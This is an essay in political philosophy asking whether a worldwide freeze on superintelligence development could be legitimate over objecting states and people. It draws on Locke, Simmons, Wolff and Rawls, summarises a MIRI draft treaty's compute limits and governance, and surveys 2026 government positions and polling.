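# Could a worldwide technology freeze be legitimate over the objections of those who reject it?

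## What a worldwide freeze is and what legitimacy means

A technology freeze is a binding decision that nobody anywhere may develop a stated technology beyond a stated point. The technology most often proposed for a freeze today is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Earlier proponents worried more about engineered organisms and self-replicating machines. People who want a freeze believe that the technology could kill a large part of humanity or permanently take control away from humans, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. Many people and some governments would be objectors, meaning that they would reject the freeze but still be bound by it.

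Legitimacy is a body's standing to make rules for people and enforce them. It is separate from the merit of the rules, since someone with no right to make a rule can still make a sensible one. Philosophers developed the idea mainly for states, each with its own territory and residents. A freeze would cover every territory at once, so parts of the theory need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

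### Why it has to bind everyone

Many rules work well enough even when some people break them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper in the philosophy of technology, discusses a much worse version of global warming as one such case. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and a few who escape penalties do little damage. But if a biological weapon were so potent that one malicious release could kill billions, a single state that failed to police its own residents would endanger every other state, even if it had a respectable motive, such as protecting its citizens' right to privacy.

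Proponents of a freeze on superintelligence think AI is like the weapon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty for such a freeze. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years.

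The argument that a freeze must be worldwide has two premises. One developer is enough to produce superintelligence, and once it exists, the harm reaches everyone, including those who stopped. If both are true, stopping most developers mainly changes who builds it and when. A partial halt may still be worth something, since Bostrom thinks even a short delay can help if protective measures arrive during it. The argument also depends heavily on the second premise. If a careful developer could keep a superintelligence under control, a state that refused to stop might gain an enormous advantage over everyone else without destroying anyone. Other states would have reason to fear that too, but they would be afraid of losing an arms race, and that familiar fear would not show that all development must stop.

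Even if both premises hold, they establish only that the freeze must reach everyone, not that everyone must agree to it, and proponents mostly don't expect universal agreement. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, with economic sanctions for some of the reluctant, and to suppress whatever dangerous development remains. Bostrom goes further, writing that so far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one dominant superpower imposed the necessary scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency. The capacity to do this, he adds, need not use "only fully legitimate means". He is describing the limits of his argument rather than recommending that outcome, which leaves the problem of legitimacy open. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each holdout a veto, but a freeze without it needs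 somebody with the right to force the holdouts to comply.

### From relinquishment to prohibition

The modern debate goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy compared twentieth-century weapons with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A nuclear bomb had required rare materials and closely held information. He thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, putting them within reach of small groups, and that their products could copy themselves. He considered and rejected two ways out, emigration into space and defensive shields. That left "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

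Joy pointed to the American decision to give up biological weapons, later embodied in the 1972 convention against them, as a success, and to the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a failure. The plan grew out of a proposal that states hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. The failure is more instructive for the problem of objectors. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, so its decision is a precedent for self-restraint but offers little guidance on stopping others.

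Joy recognized that enforcement would need a verification regime on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action. But his hope depended on agreement ("If we could agree, as a species"), and he did not work out what anyone might do to those who never agree. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied within months that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response.

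Bostrom gave the worry a definition. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

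- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely, so that many actors follow their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doubts that freezes can serve as a general remedy because he considers halting all invention unrealistic, though he thinks curbs on particularly dangerous lines of work can make sense. His more general remedies are far more effective policing and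 far stronger global governance, and enforcing a freeze on unwilling states would require a good deal of both.

The call for a prohibition reached a much wider public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The campaign's page lists 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. They include religious leaders and political figures from the left and right.

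People disagreed at once about whether the statement called for a ban. Bloomberg Law's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). But Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site dates to the following March. The difference is slight for a laboratory that wants to go ahead, because it would not be allowed to build superintelligence until somebody certified that both conditions held.

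In that sentence, the signatories make public "buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. They don't specify who would impose or enforce it, or which public has to be persuaded. The institute released a poll alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it, and only 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. The poll is some evidence of opinion in one country, though the institute has a stake in the result. It gives nobody authority over the other 36 per cent, let alone over people in countries that weren't polled.

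### Wisdom, right and duty

People arguing about a freeze tend to conflate three questions: whether it would be wise, whether anyone has the right to impose it, and whether objectors have a duty to obey it. Someone can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) distinguishes between a state's justification and its legitimacy. Justifying an institution means answering objections to it by showing that it is morally acceptable and more advantageous than doing without it. Legitimacy, as he uses the word, is the moral right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on certain people, to have them comply, and to coerce those who don't. An institution can be justified and still lack this right over you.

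Simmons compares the state to an insurance company. Suppose the company is efficient and charitable and sells good policies at a fair price. It's good that the company exists, and its customers have chosen well. But it has no right to enrol you and send you a bill unless something has happened between you and the company to give it that right, ordinarily your agreement to buy a policy. Simmons thinks the same is true of the state. Its legitimacy therefore depends on its history with each person, so it may have a right to rule some of its residents but not their neighbours. A freeze could likewise be legitimate towards those who accepted it and illegitimate towards those who did not.

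For Simmons, the right to rule and the duty to obey imply each other. Some philosophers separate them and treat legitimacy as a bare permission to coerce, which by itself gives the people coerced no duty to comply. On that weaker view, an inspector might do no wrong by shutting down a laboratory, even if its staff also do no wrong by refusing to help him. The staff might still have a duty to stop their work, because everybody has a duty not to harm others whether or not a treaty exists. Simmons also accepts that anyone may perform some acts without special authority, such as restraining a would-be rapist or pushing a drowning swimmer away from a lifeboat that he would otherwise swamp. Stopping one reckless project might be an act of that kind, but governing all research of a certain type for decades is harder to justify in this way.

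Simmons takes his position from John Locke and calls it the minority one. The rival view descends from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody's rights are secure outside a common legal order. Everyone therefore has a duty to enter one, and the case for having a state is also the case for its authority. Simmons answers that states manage perfectly well without every resident's participation, so a few may stay out without wronging anyone. This is a good answer about states, but it fits a freeze badly. If its proponents are right about the danger, a freeze cannot succeed if even a few stay out, and Simmons excuses the unwilling only where an arrangement can succeed without them. Yet he also holds that when an institution would collapse because unwilling people merely declined to take part, this counts against its right to coerce them. Much therefore depends on whether an objector who goes on developing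 the technology is merely declining to take part or is exposing others to harm. The insurance customer who keeps his money is clearly just declining, but a laboratory training a superintelligence may be exposing others to harm.

### Three kinds of consent

Consent is agreement that creates an obligation, and for a Lockean it is the main way a governing body acquires rights over a free person. Consent has to be free and informed, though it need not be wise.

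Express consent is stated outright, as when a government ratifies a treaty or a person signs a contract. Tacit consent is given through conduct that counts as agreement, as when a committee chair asks for objections and the members, who could easily speak up, stay silent. Locke thought that people consent tacitly to a government by living in its territory. Simmons finds this inadequate, since most people never chose where they live and existing states claim nearly all habitable land. The problem is worse for a worldwide freeze, because living on Earth can hardly count as agreeing to anything.

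Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under stated conditions, for instance if she were well informed and willing to accept fair terms. Nobody has actually agreed to anything, so Simmons counts it as evidence about how good an institution is, which bears on justification rather than legitimacy. Philosophers closer to Kant, such as John Rawls, think it can do much to establish legitimacy as well.

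### Four kinds of objector

A worldwide freeze would face at least four groups of objectors with different complaints, and an argument that answers one group may not answer another.

**A state that refuses** has declined to sign, or has signed and later withdrawn. It objects that other states are making law for it.

**A citizen who disagrees with a consenting state.** A citizen may think the freeze is a mistake even though her government has ratified it. Whether the treaty binds her depends on what authority her government already had over her. Simmons believes that no existing state is legitimate towards even a majority of its subjects. If so, a state's consent gives the treaty very little authority over its citizens. Few people would go that far, but those who think that governments do speak for dissenters still have to explain how far that authority extends, and whether it covers a ban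 that no later government could undo.

**A citizen who favours the freeze in a refusing state** doesn't object herself, but her state objects in her name. She belongs here because any penalty on the state, such as economic sanctions, would fall on her too, and because her support for the freeze means we can't assume that a government's refusal expresses the will of its people.

**People not yet born** can neither consent nor refuse, and a long freeze would bind them from birth. Rawls described the basic institutions of a society as ones "we enter only at birth and exit only by death", and a permanent worldwide freeze would fit that description better than any state does, since people can sometimes emigrate from a state. Future people also have the most to lose if the freeze's proponents are right about extinction, so it isn't clear which side they would take.

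### The order of the tests

To judge whether a freeze is legitimate, we must first specify exactly what it forbids and for how long, and find out who rejects it and why. The next question is whether anything, including hypothetical agreement, can replace the consent of people who have refused. States that refuse have a further defence in international law, which may or may not allow others to override them. If a vote is to settle the matter, somebody must decide whose votes count and how large a majority is enough. Those who lose may ask to leave or to be exempt. If the freeze would fail without them, compelling them needs a separate justification, with limits on who may do it and how. Finally, some proponents fear a future in which humans survive but an AI system holds final power over them, and an objector living under a freeze she never accepted may reasonably ask how different her own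 position is.

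## State the freeze exactly and find out who rejects it

People who say they reject "a freeze" may be rejecting different things. A chemist might welcome a halt to work on superintelligence but be appalled by one that covered her own laboratory. A government might accept a five-year halt but not a permanent one, or accept a halt run by a body in which it has a vote but not one run by a body that two larger powers control. So before asking whether objectors have a good complaint, we need to specify what the freeze forbids, how long it lasts, who can end it, and who runs it in the meantime.

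The terms of a freeze also affect how its supporters can answer those who reject it. If the freeze comes up for renewal, they can tell the people who lost the vote to campaign for the next one. If it forbids one dangerous line of work, they can point to the danger. Supporters of a permanent freeze on all technology can give neither answer, and they would have to explain why harmless research must stop too.

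### Giving up one technology or all of them

Bostrom takes dangerous inventions very seriously, but he still thinks giving up technology in general would be a disaster. He uses "technology" unusually broadly, to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people as well as machines, so stopping its development completely would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing things. Even if somebody managed it, Bostrom argues, the world would lose so much that the freeze would be an existential catastrophe in its own right, of a kind he calls "permanent stagnation".

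By his definition, a total freeze would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died from it. The term covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent blighting of its potential for realising value. A civilisation that could never again invent a medicine or a source of energy might last a very long time, but it would have lost most of what it could have become. On this view, anyone who wanted a total freeze in order to prevent an existential catastrophe would be choosing one to avoid another.

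How convincing this is depends on how much weight unrealised possibilities deserve. Someone who cares mainly about people who are already alive, or who finds the present level of technology good enough, can agree that stagnation would be a great pity without thinking it as bad as extinction. But however much weight those possibilities deserve, a total halt would stop protective inventions along with dangerous ones. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent the damage. If the world were already exposed to, say, engineered diseases when a total freeze began, it would stay exposed.

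Bostrom is much more favourable to limited restrictions. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any method that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or in a smaller plant removes an obstacle to building bombs, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. He also recommends slowing down dangerous technologies in general and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because it's better to have the defence before the weapon. This requires some way to tell in advance which inventions are dangerous. Bostrom admits that, to allow for this, he has to modify his image of drawing balls from an urn by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour.

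Superintelligence doesn't fit the uranium example very well. Bostrom thinks the world would lose little by neglecting laser enrichment, but Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt on superintelligence would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A narrow freeze can still cause large losses, so someone can object to those losses without misunderstanding the freeze's scope.

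### The two test cases

Two invented freezes are the test cases. The narrow freeze halts only superintelligence, for 20 years, with a vote every five years on whether to continue. The broad freeze permanently halts all advanced technology, with no procedure for ending it. They are deliberately very different, because an argument for compelling objectors that works equally well for both probably proves too much.

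Both cases use the same assumed levels of support. Of the 193 member states of the United Nations, 150 accept the freeze and 43 refuse. Of the world's 8.2 billion people, 70 per cent (5.74 billion) are in favour and 30 per cent (2.46 billion) are against. In reality the broad freeze would surely be less popular than the narrow one, but if support is the same for both, any difference in the verdict must come from the terms of the two freezes.

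Some opponents of the freeze will live in states that accepted it, and some supporters in states that refused it, so counting states gives a different picture from counting people. Suppose that 2 billion people live in the 43 refusing states and that 60 per cent of them oppose the freeze. Those states then contain 1.2 billion opponents and 800 million supporters. The other 1.26 billion opponents live in accepting states, where they make up about a fifth of the population. On these figures, just over half of the people who reject the freeze have governments that agreed to it.

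The stipulation also leaves open which states refuse. The 43 least populous UN members have well under 1 per cent of the world's people between them, while the United States, China and India together have about two-fifths. Forty-three small island states with no large data centres could refuse a freeze on superintelligence without much endangering it, but refusal by the United States alone might make it pointless.

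The count omits Taiwan because it isn't a UN member, yet Scher and colleagues describe it as the producer of most of the world's AI chips. They would like Taiwan to declare itself bound and admit inspectors without becoming a party, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would be convenient for everyone else, but the Taiwanese would take on obligations without getting a seat among the parties.

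### What the MIRI draft would stop

Anyone who wants to enforce a freeze on superintelligence needs a rule that inspectors can check. Scher and colleagues try to provide one in a detailed treaty they drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with commentary, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. They define superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can say with confidence what a new system will be able to do before it is trained, so the treaty would regulate the amount of computing used in training.

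They measure this in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One such operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model over and over again, and the total count of operations shows how large the effort was. The draft sets two main thresholds:

- Below 10^22 FLOP (ten billion trillion operations), anyone under a party's jurisdiction may train a model without asking.
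- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get permission before it starts.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

A developer with sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. With 100,000 of them, the developer would pass the upper threshold in under three hours. The drafters would therefore also require any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them.

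The upper limit is lower than what developers had already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much computing for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could continue to use these models, but the drafters would ban further training on them that used more than 10^23 FLOP. Somebody who supports stopping where we are might well object to moving the permitted frontier backwards. The drafters answer that nobody knows which scale of training is dangerous, so a limit should leave room for error.

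Limits on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then build it without asking anyone. The drafters conclude that the treaty must restrict research too. They would restrict work on:

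- better ways of training general-purpose AI
- training methods that spread the work over many small sites or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort restricted research into a "controlled" class, which states must monitor, and a "prohibited" class, which nobody may fund, teach, publish or host. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The drafters call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but say they see no way around it.

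I think this is where the word "narrow" becomes misleading.

 

A chip engineer who has never thought about superintelligence could have her work become illegal. What the treaty restricts could also change after states have signed it. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could act alone to change the thresholds or the definition of restricted research, but the change would need approval from the treaty's governing council to last more than thirty days.

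### Who would run it

That council, the Executive Council, would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would choose the head of the technical body, set policy and approve surprise inspections. It could act only if every member agreed, and any member could veto the technical body's proposals. Before anyone in any member state began a training run between the two thresholds, inspectors from both countries would have to be present and approve it in writing.

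Scher and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. No agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and an agreement is easier to adjust when few governments must approve changes. They expect that other powerful states may join the council, and they leave the choice of states to negotiation.

Each of the other states could send a representative to the division that interprets the research restrictions, ask for an inspection, or lodge a complaint, including one that another state had used force improperly. They could all attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, and the council could invite a few of them to join its discussions. But the council would rule on the complaints and would need consensus to order an inspection, so it seems that either founding member could block an inspection of its own facilities or a finding against itself.

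The rule on amendments is the most troubling for anyone who cares about consent. The drafters write in their commentary that major revisions require substantial support from the parties, but the article requires only consensus in the council, which at first means two governments. The council must send its proposals to the other states and explain them, but those states get no vote, and the article gives them no right to stay under the old text. If the United States and China were both among the 150 accepting states in the stipulated world, the other 148 would be in this position. A state could ratify the treaty in complete agreement with it and object a few years later because the council had amended it, even if the state's own views had not changed.

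Such a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving the organisation, it would remain under the prohibition and face action by the others if it tried to build superintelligence.

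The treaty would have no end date. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: several years of success at solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods work, strong controls against misuse, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add others, such as a remedy for mass unemployment. These conditions appear in the drafters' discussion, but the articles don't make them a legal trigger, so ending the freeze would presumably take a decision by the council. Either founding member could then prolong it by withholding agreement. The draft is fairly close to the narrow freeze in scope but closer to the broad one in duration, although its drafters plainly want the freeze to end and think that could take decades.

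### What would happen to states that stay out

Under the draft, only parties could own or operate AI hardware that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders would be denied by default. Sales of other advanced chips would need the technical body's authorisation, and "advanced" is defined loosely enough to cover ordinary phone processors. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing from a party over the internet, though parties could cut this off too.

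Beyond trade, the draft provides for "Protective Actions" against members and outsiders alike, from sabotaging computer systems to military strikes on AI hardware. These are supposed to be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Whether states may permissibly use force on outsiders is a separate question, but one definition in the draft makes it more pressing. Anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Only members can get exemptions, so if a refusing state trained a large medical model, members could treat it as though it were building superintelligence.

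### What governments have said

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. Governments' statements in the autumn of 2026 support this, but American statements about controlling "superintelligence" cover much more than the systems that a narrow freeze would stop. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and his administration now calls AI in general "superintelligence".

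The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to the technology news site MeriTalk. He wanted each country to regulate for itself. Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he also saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He therefore rejected both parts of the narrow freeze: stopping development and giving anyone worldwide authority to order a stop.

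Washington has since become more willing to talk to China. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the channel was still not working (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

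After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that both men wanted humans involved in any military decision that an AI system makes. Frudd (2026), in the Epoch Times report *Bessent*, also quoted Trump as saying that both sides wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. It would be unwise to rely much on these remarks, because Trump was still declaring his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" and, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. Scher and colleagues include hotlines and joint declarations among the early steps they imagine on the way to their treaty, but governments can take those steps for their own reasons without intending to go further.

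China is less hostile to international control, though it isn't calling for a stop. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. A few days earlier, when asked about an American-led agreement on supply chains, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Smaller states could make the same complaint about a council of the United States and China.

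Some other governments want more control over frontier AI. On 21 September leaders issued a joint appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 states, since two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. They ask for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

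These 20 states are asking for regulation and shouldn't be counted as supporters of a freeze. An institution like the one they describe might one day order a halt, but they haven't proposed giving it that power. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that the appeal does not outright suggest even a slowdown. Three of the 20 (Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) evidently see no conflict between controlling AI and expanding it, since in November they also signed the American-led supply-chain agreement, which is meant to protect investment and growth in AI.

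The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went somewhat further, calling for "responsible pacing", which suggests slowing down. The demand to stop came from campaigners. In the same week, the head of the Future of Life Institute called on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI systems that improve themselves (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Even this would have each government act within its own borders and markets, and it doesn't settle what should happen to a government that refuses.

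So the assumption that 150 governments favour the freeze is far from the actual situation. In these statements, the leading AI power rejects a worldwide halt outright, its main rival hasn't asked for one, and the 20 states most publicly worried about control have asked for something milder.

The 20 include poorer countries such as Kenya and Moldova and richer ones such as Norway and Singapore. In their appeal, they say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The MIRI draft gives poorer states some reason to worry about this. Members would keep access to supervised AI, but the whole council would have to agree before chip-making equipment could move between members, and it could also cap the number of AI chips the world produces each year. A poor country that hoped to build its own industry would need permission from two governments that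 already have one. It might share the fears about superintelligence and still object to a freeze that preserved the present ranking of countries.

### What the public thinks

A government's position is a poor guide to what its citizens want, and a state that rejects a freeze can contain people who support one. While the White House was rejecting global controls, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

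There is much less evidence about ordinary people. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so the poll doesn't show that most people in the world want a freeze. It also doesn't show whether people in poorer countries would be more or less willing to stop. They might have more to gain from cheap expert advice, and less influence over the companies that provide it.

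The question that the 64 per cent answered also omits important details, such as how long the freeze might last. Someone who expects scientists to agree within three years may say yes but strongly oppose a freeze lasting twenty. The 31 per cent who neither said yes nor backed unregulated development presumably include people who want strict rules while development continues, so it would be wrong to count them as either supporting a freeze or opposing all restraint.

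To justify a figure like 70 per cent, a pollster would have to survey the most populous countries, especially India and China, and ask separately about regulating AI, slowing it down and stopping it. The pollster would also have to specify how long the halt would last and who would run it, and ask whether respondents would impose it on countries that refuse, because people can want their own government to stop and still doubt that it has any right to make other governments do the same.

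## Test whether anything can stand in for the objectors' consent

Even if a poll found that 70 per cent of humanity wanted the narrow freeze, the other 2.46 billion people would not have agreed to it. Every state faces a smaller version of this problem, because it makes laws for residents who never accepted its authority. Philosophers have long worked on that problem and have proposed several reasons why such people might be bound anyway. They were mostly thinking about taxes, courts and armies, but some of their arguments work better for a freeze than for a state.

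### Joining a society and accepting its majority

The usual answer to people who lose a vote is that the majority decides. Locke's classic defence of majority rule, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), depends on each member having first consented to join the community. He argues that people are naturally free, so nobody can come under political power without his own consent. When people agree to form a community, they create a single body, which can move only one way at a time and so must go where the greater part carries it. Anyone who joins therefore undertakes to accept the majority's decisions, including those he voted against. If he had to obey only the decrees he liked, he would be as free as before and his agreement would mean nothing. Locke adds that requiring unanimity every time would be unworkable, because illness, business and differences of opinion would dissolve the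 community almost as soon as it formed.

This gives the majority a right only over people who joined. Locke lets any group form a community because doing so leaves everyone outside it as free as they were, which a worldwide freeze would not do. Nobody has ever founded a community of all humanity with the power to act as one body. States have joined the United Nations, but they did not give a majority of its members a general power to legislate for the rest. On this reasoning, the 150 accepting states can bind themselves but not the other 43, which never joined.

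Critics told Locke that history records no founding agreements of the kind he described. He answered that governments are older than written records, and he cited Rome and Venice as cities founded by free men who chose to unite. Even if that reply works for ancient cities, it can't help here, because an agreement among all living people would have to be recent, and people would know about it.

A supporter of the freeze might argue that the objectors consented in two stages, with citizens consenting to their states and states consenting to the treaty. That would cover the 1.26 billion objectors in accepting states if they had consented to their governments, but few people have done so expressly. Locke counted residence as tacit consent, but this assumes that people have somewhere else to go. The argument would not cover the 1.2 billion objectors whose governments refused the treaty.

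Locke also denies that anyone can bind his descendants. A father may attach conditions to the land he leaves his son, but he can't promise away the son's liberty, and a child who comes of age chooses for himself which government to join. A baby born on the first day of the narrow freeze would turn 18 two years before it ended. Under the broad freeze, within about a century almost no one living under the ban would have had a part in adopting it. So under the strict consent theory, neither freeze would be legitimate over objectors, and the broad one would eventually lose even the consent it started with.

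### Wolff's demand for unanimity

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff rejects even the step Locke thought safe, the promise to accept a majority's decisions. In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), Wolff defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and obeying as doing what someone tells you because he tells you. But he thinks every adult also has a duty to work out for himself what he ought to do, which he calls autonomy. Authority conflicts with this duty because a person who obeys has stopped deciding for himself. The only arrangement Wolff finds that reconciles them is one in which everyone votes on every law and a single vote can defeat it, so each person obeys only what he himself has willed. In his view, a promise to accept the majority's decisions does create an obligation, but only by giving up autonomy, and people could just as well have promised to obey a king,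 or a dictator chosen by lot each day.

On this view, elected representatives can't consent on behalf of objectors. Even a unanimous vote in parliament binds only the deputies. If all 193 governments ratified a freeze, the freeze would still have no authority over the 8.2 billion people they represent.

Wolff's argument is hard to use against a freeze in particular, because if no existing state has authority, a speed limit lacks it as much as a permanent ban on invention does. He also weakens his case by conceding that it is reasonable to put yourself in your doctor's hands. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable to refuse. Someone who defers to doctors about medicine might also defer to a panel of scientists about superintelligence.

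Wolff answers that people who surrender their judgement for good reasons have still surrendered it, and that some governments without authority can deserve more support than others. He imagines himself on a sinking ship, following the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would do harm. He does so without accepting that the captain has any right to command him, and he would follow a passenger's orders too if everyone else were following them.

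Supporters of a freeze would welcome that sort of cooperation, but the passenger agrees that the ship is sinking, and many objectors to a freeze don't believe they are in such danger. On Wolff's view, neither freeze has authority over them, and whether they should go along with the narrow one depends on their own estimate of the danger. It is hard to see what estimate would lead anyone to go along with the broad one, which would also stop work on technology that could protect them.

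### What people would have agreed to

If real agreement is out of reach, perhaps the agreement people would give under fairer conditions can stand in for it. In the best-known version, Rawls's "original position", representatives choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about the world but not their own wealth, talents, beliefs or generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains that Hobbes and Locke had used the idea of a social contract to argue for the legitimacy of political authority, and that Rawls gave it the larger job of selecting principles of justice.

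Someone could adapt the device to a freeze by asking which terms people would accept if they didn't know the facts that bias them, such as whether they own shares in an AI company. If they would accept the freeze, an actual objector is refusing something she would have thought fair had she not known her own place in the world.

The narrow freeze has a reasonable chance of passing. People who didn't know when they would live would be very afraid of extinction, and if superintelligence seemed fairly likely to cause it, they would probably accept a 20-year wait that seemed likely to help. They would have to weigh this against the chance of dying during those 20 years from a disease that a superintelligence could have cured. They would surely reject the broad freeze, because they would have a good chance of belonging to a later generation, and later generations would never get any new medicines.

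The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in 1973, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. You have no right to take it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted that price on Monday.

Rawls's defenders reply that the imagined agreement is a way of finding out which terms are fair, not a kind of promise, and that people may have reason to accept fair terms whether or not they agreed to them. This is a good reply, though it concedes Simmons's point that the agreement itself doesn't bind anyone. Doctors also rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient who would want the operation, but they may not do so when a conscious patient has just refused, as living objectors have. People not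 yet born are closer to the unconscious patient, so hypothetical consent may be the best anyone can do for them, and in their case it favours the narrow freeze and condemns the broad one.

### Benefits nobody asked for

The principle of fair play bases obligation on benefits that people have actually received. H. L. A. Hart stated it in 1955, and Rawls developed it in the following decade. It applies when a group runs a scheme that benefits all its members and works because they accept limits on their freedom. Someone who takes the benefit while ignoring the limits exploits the others, so they have a right that he accept the limits too, even if he never promised to.

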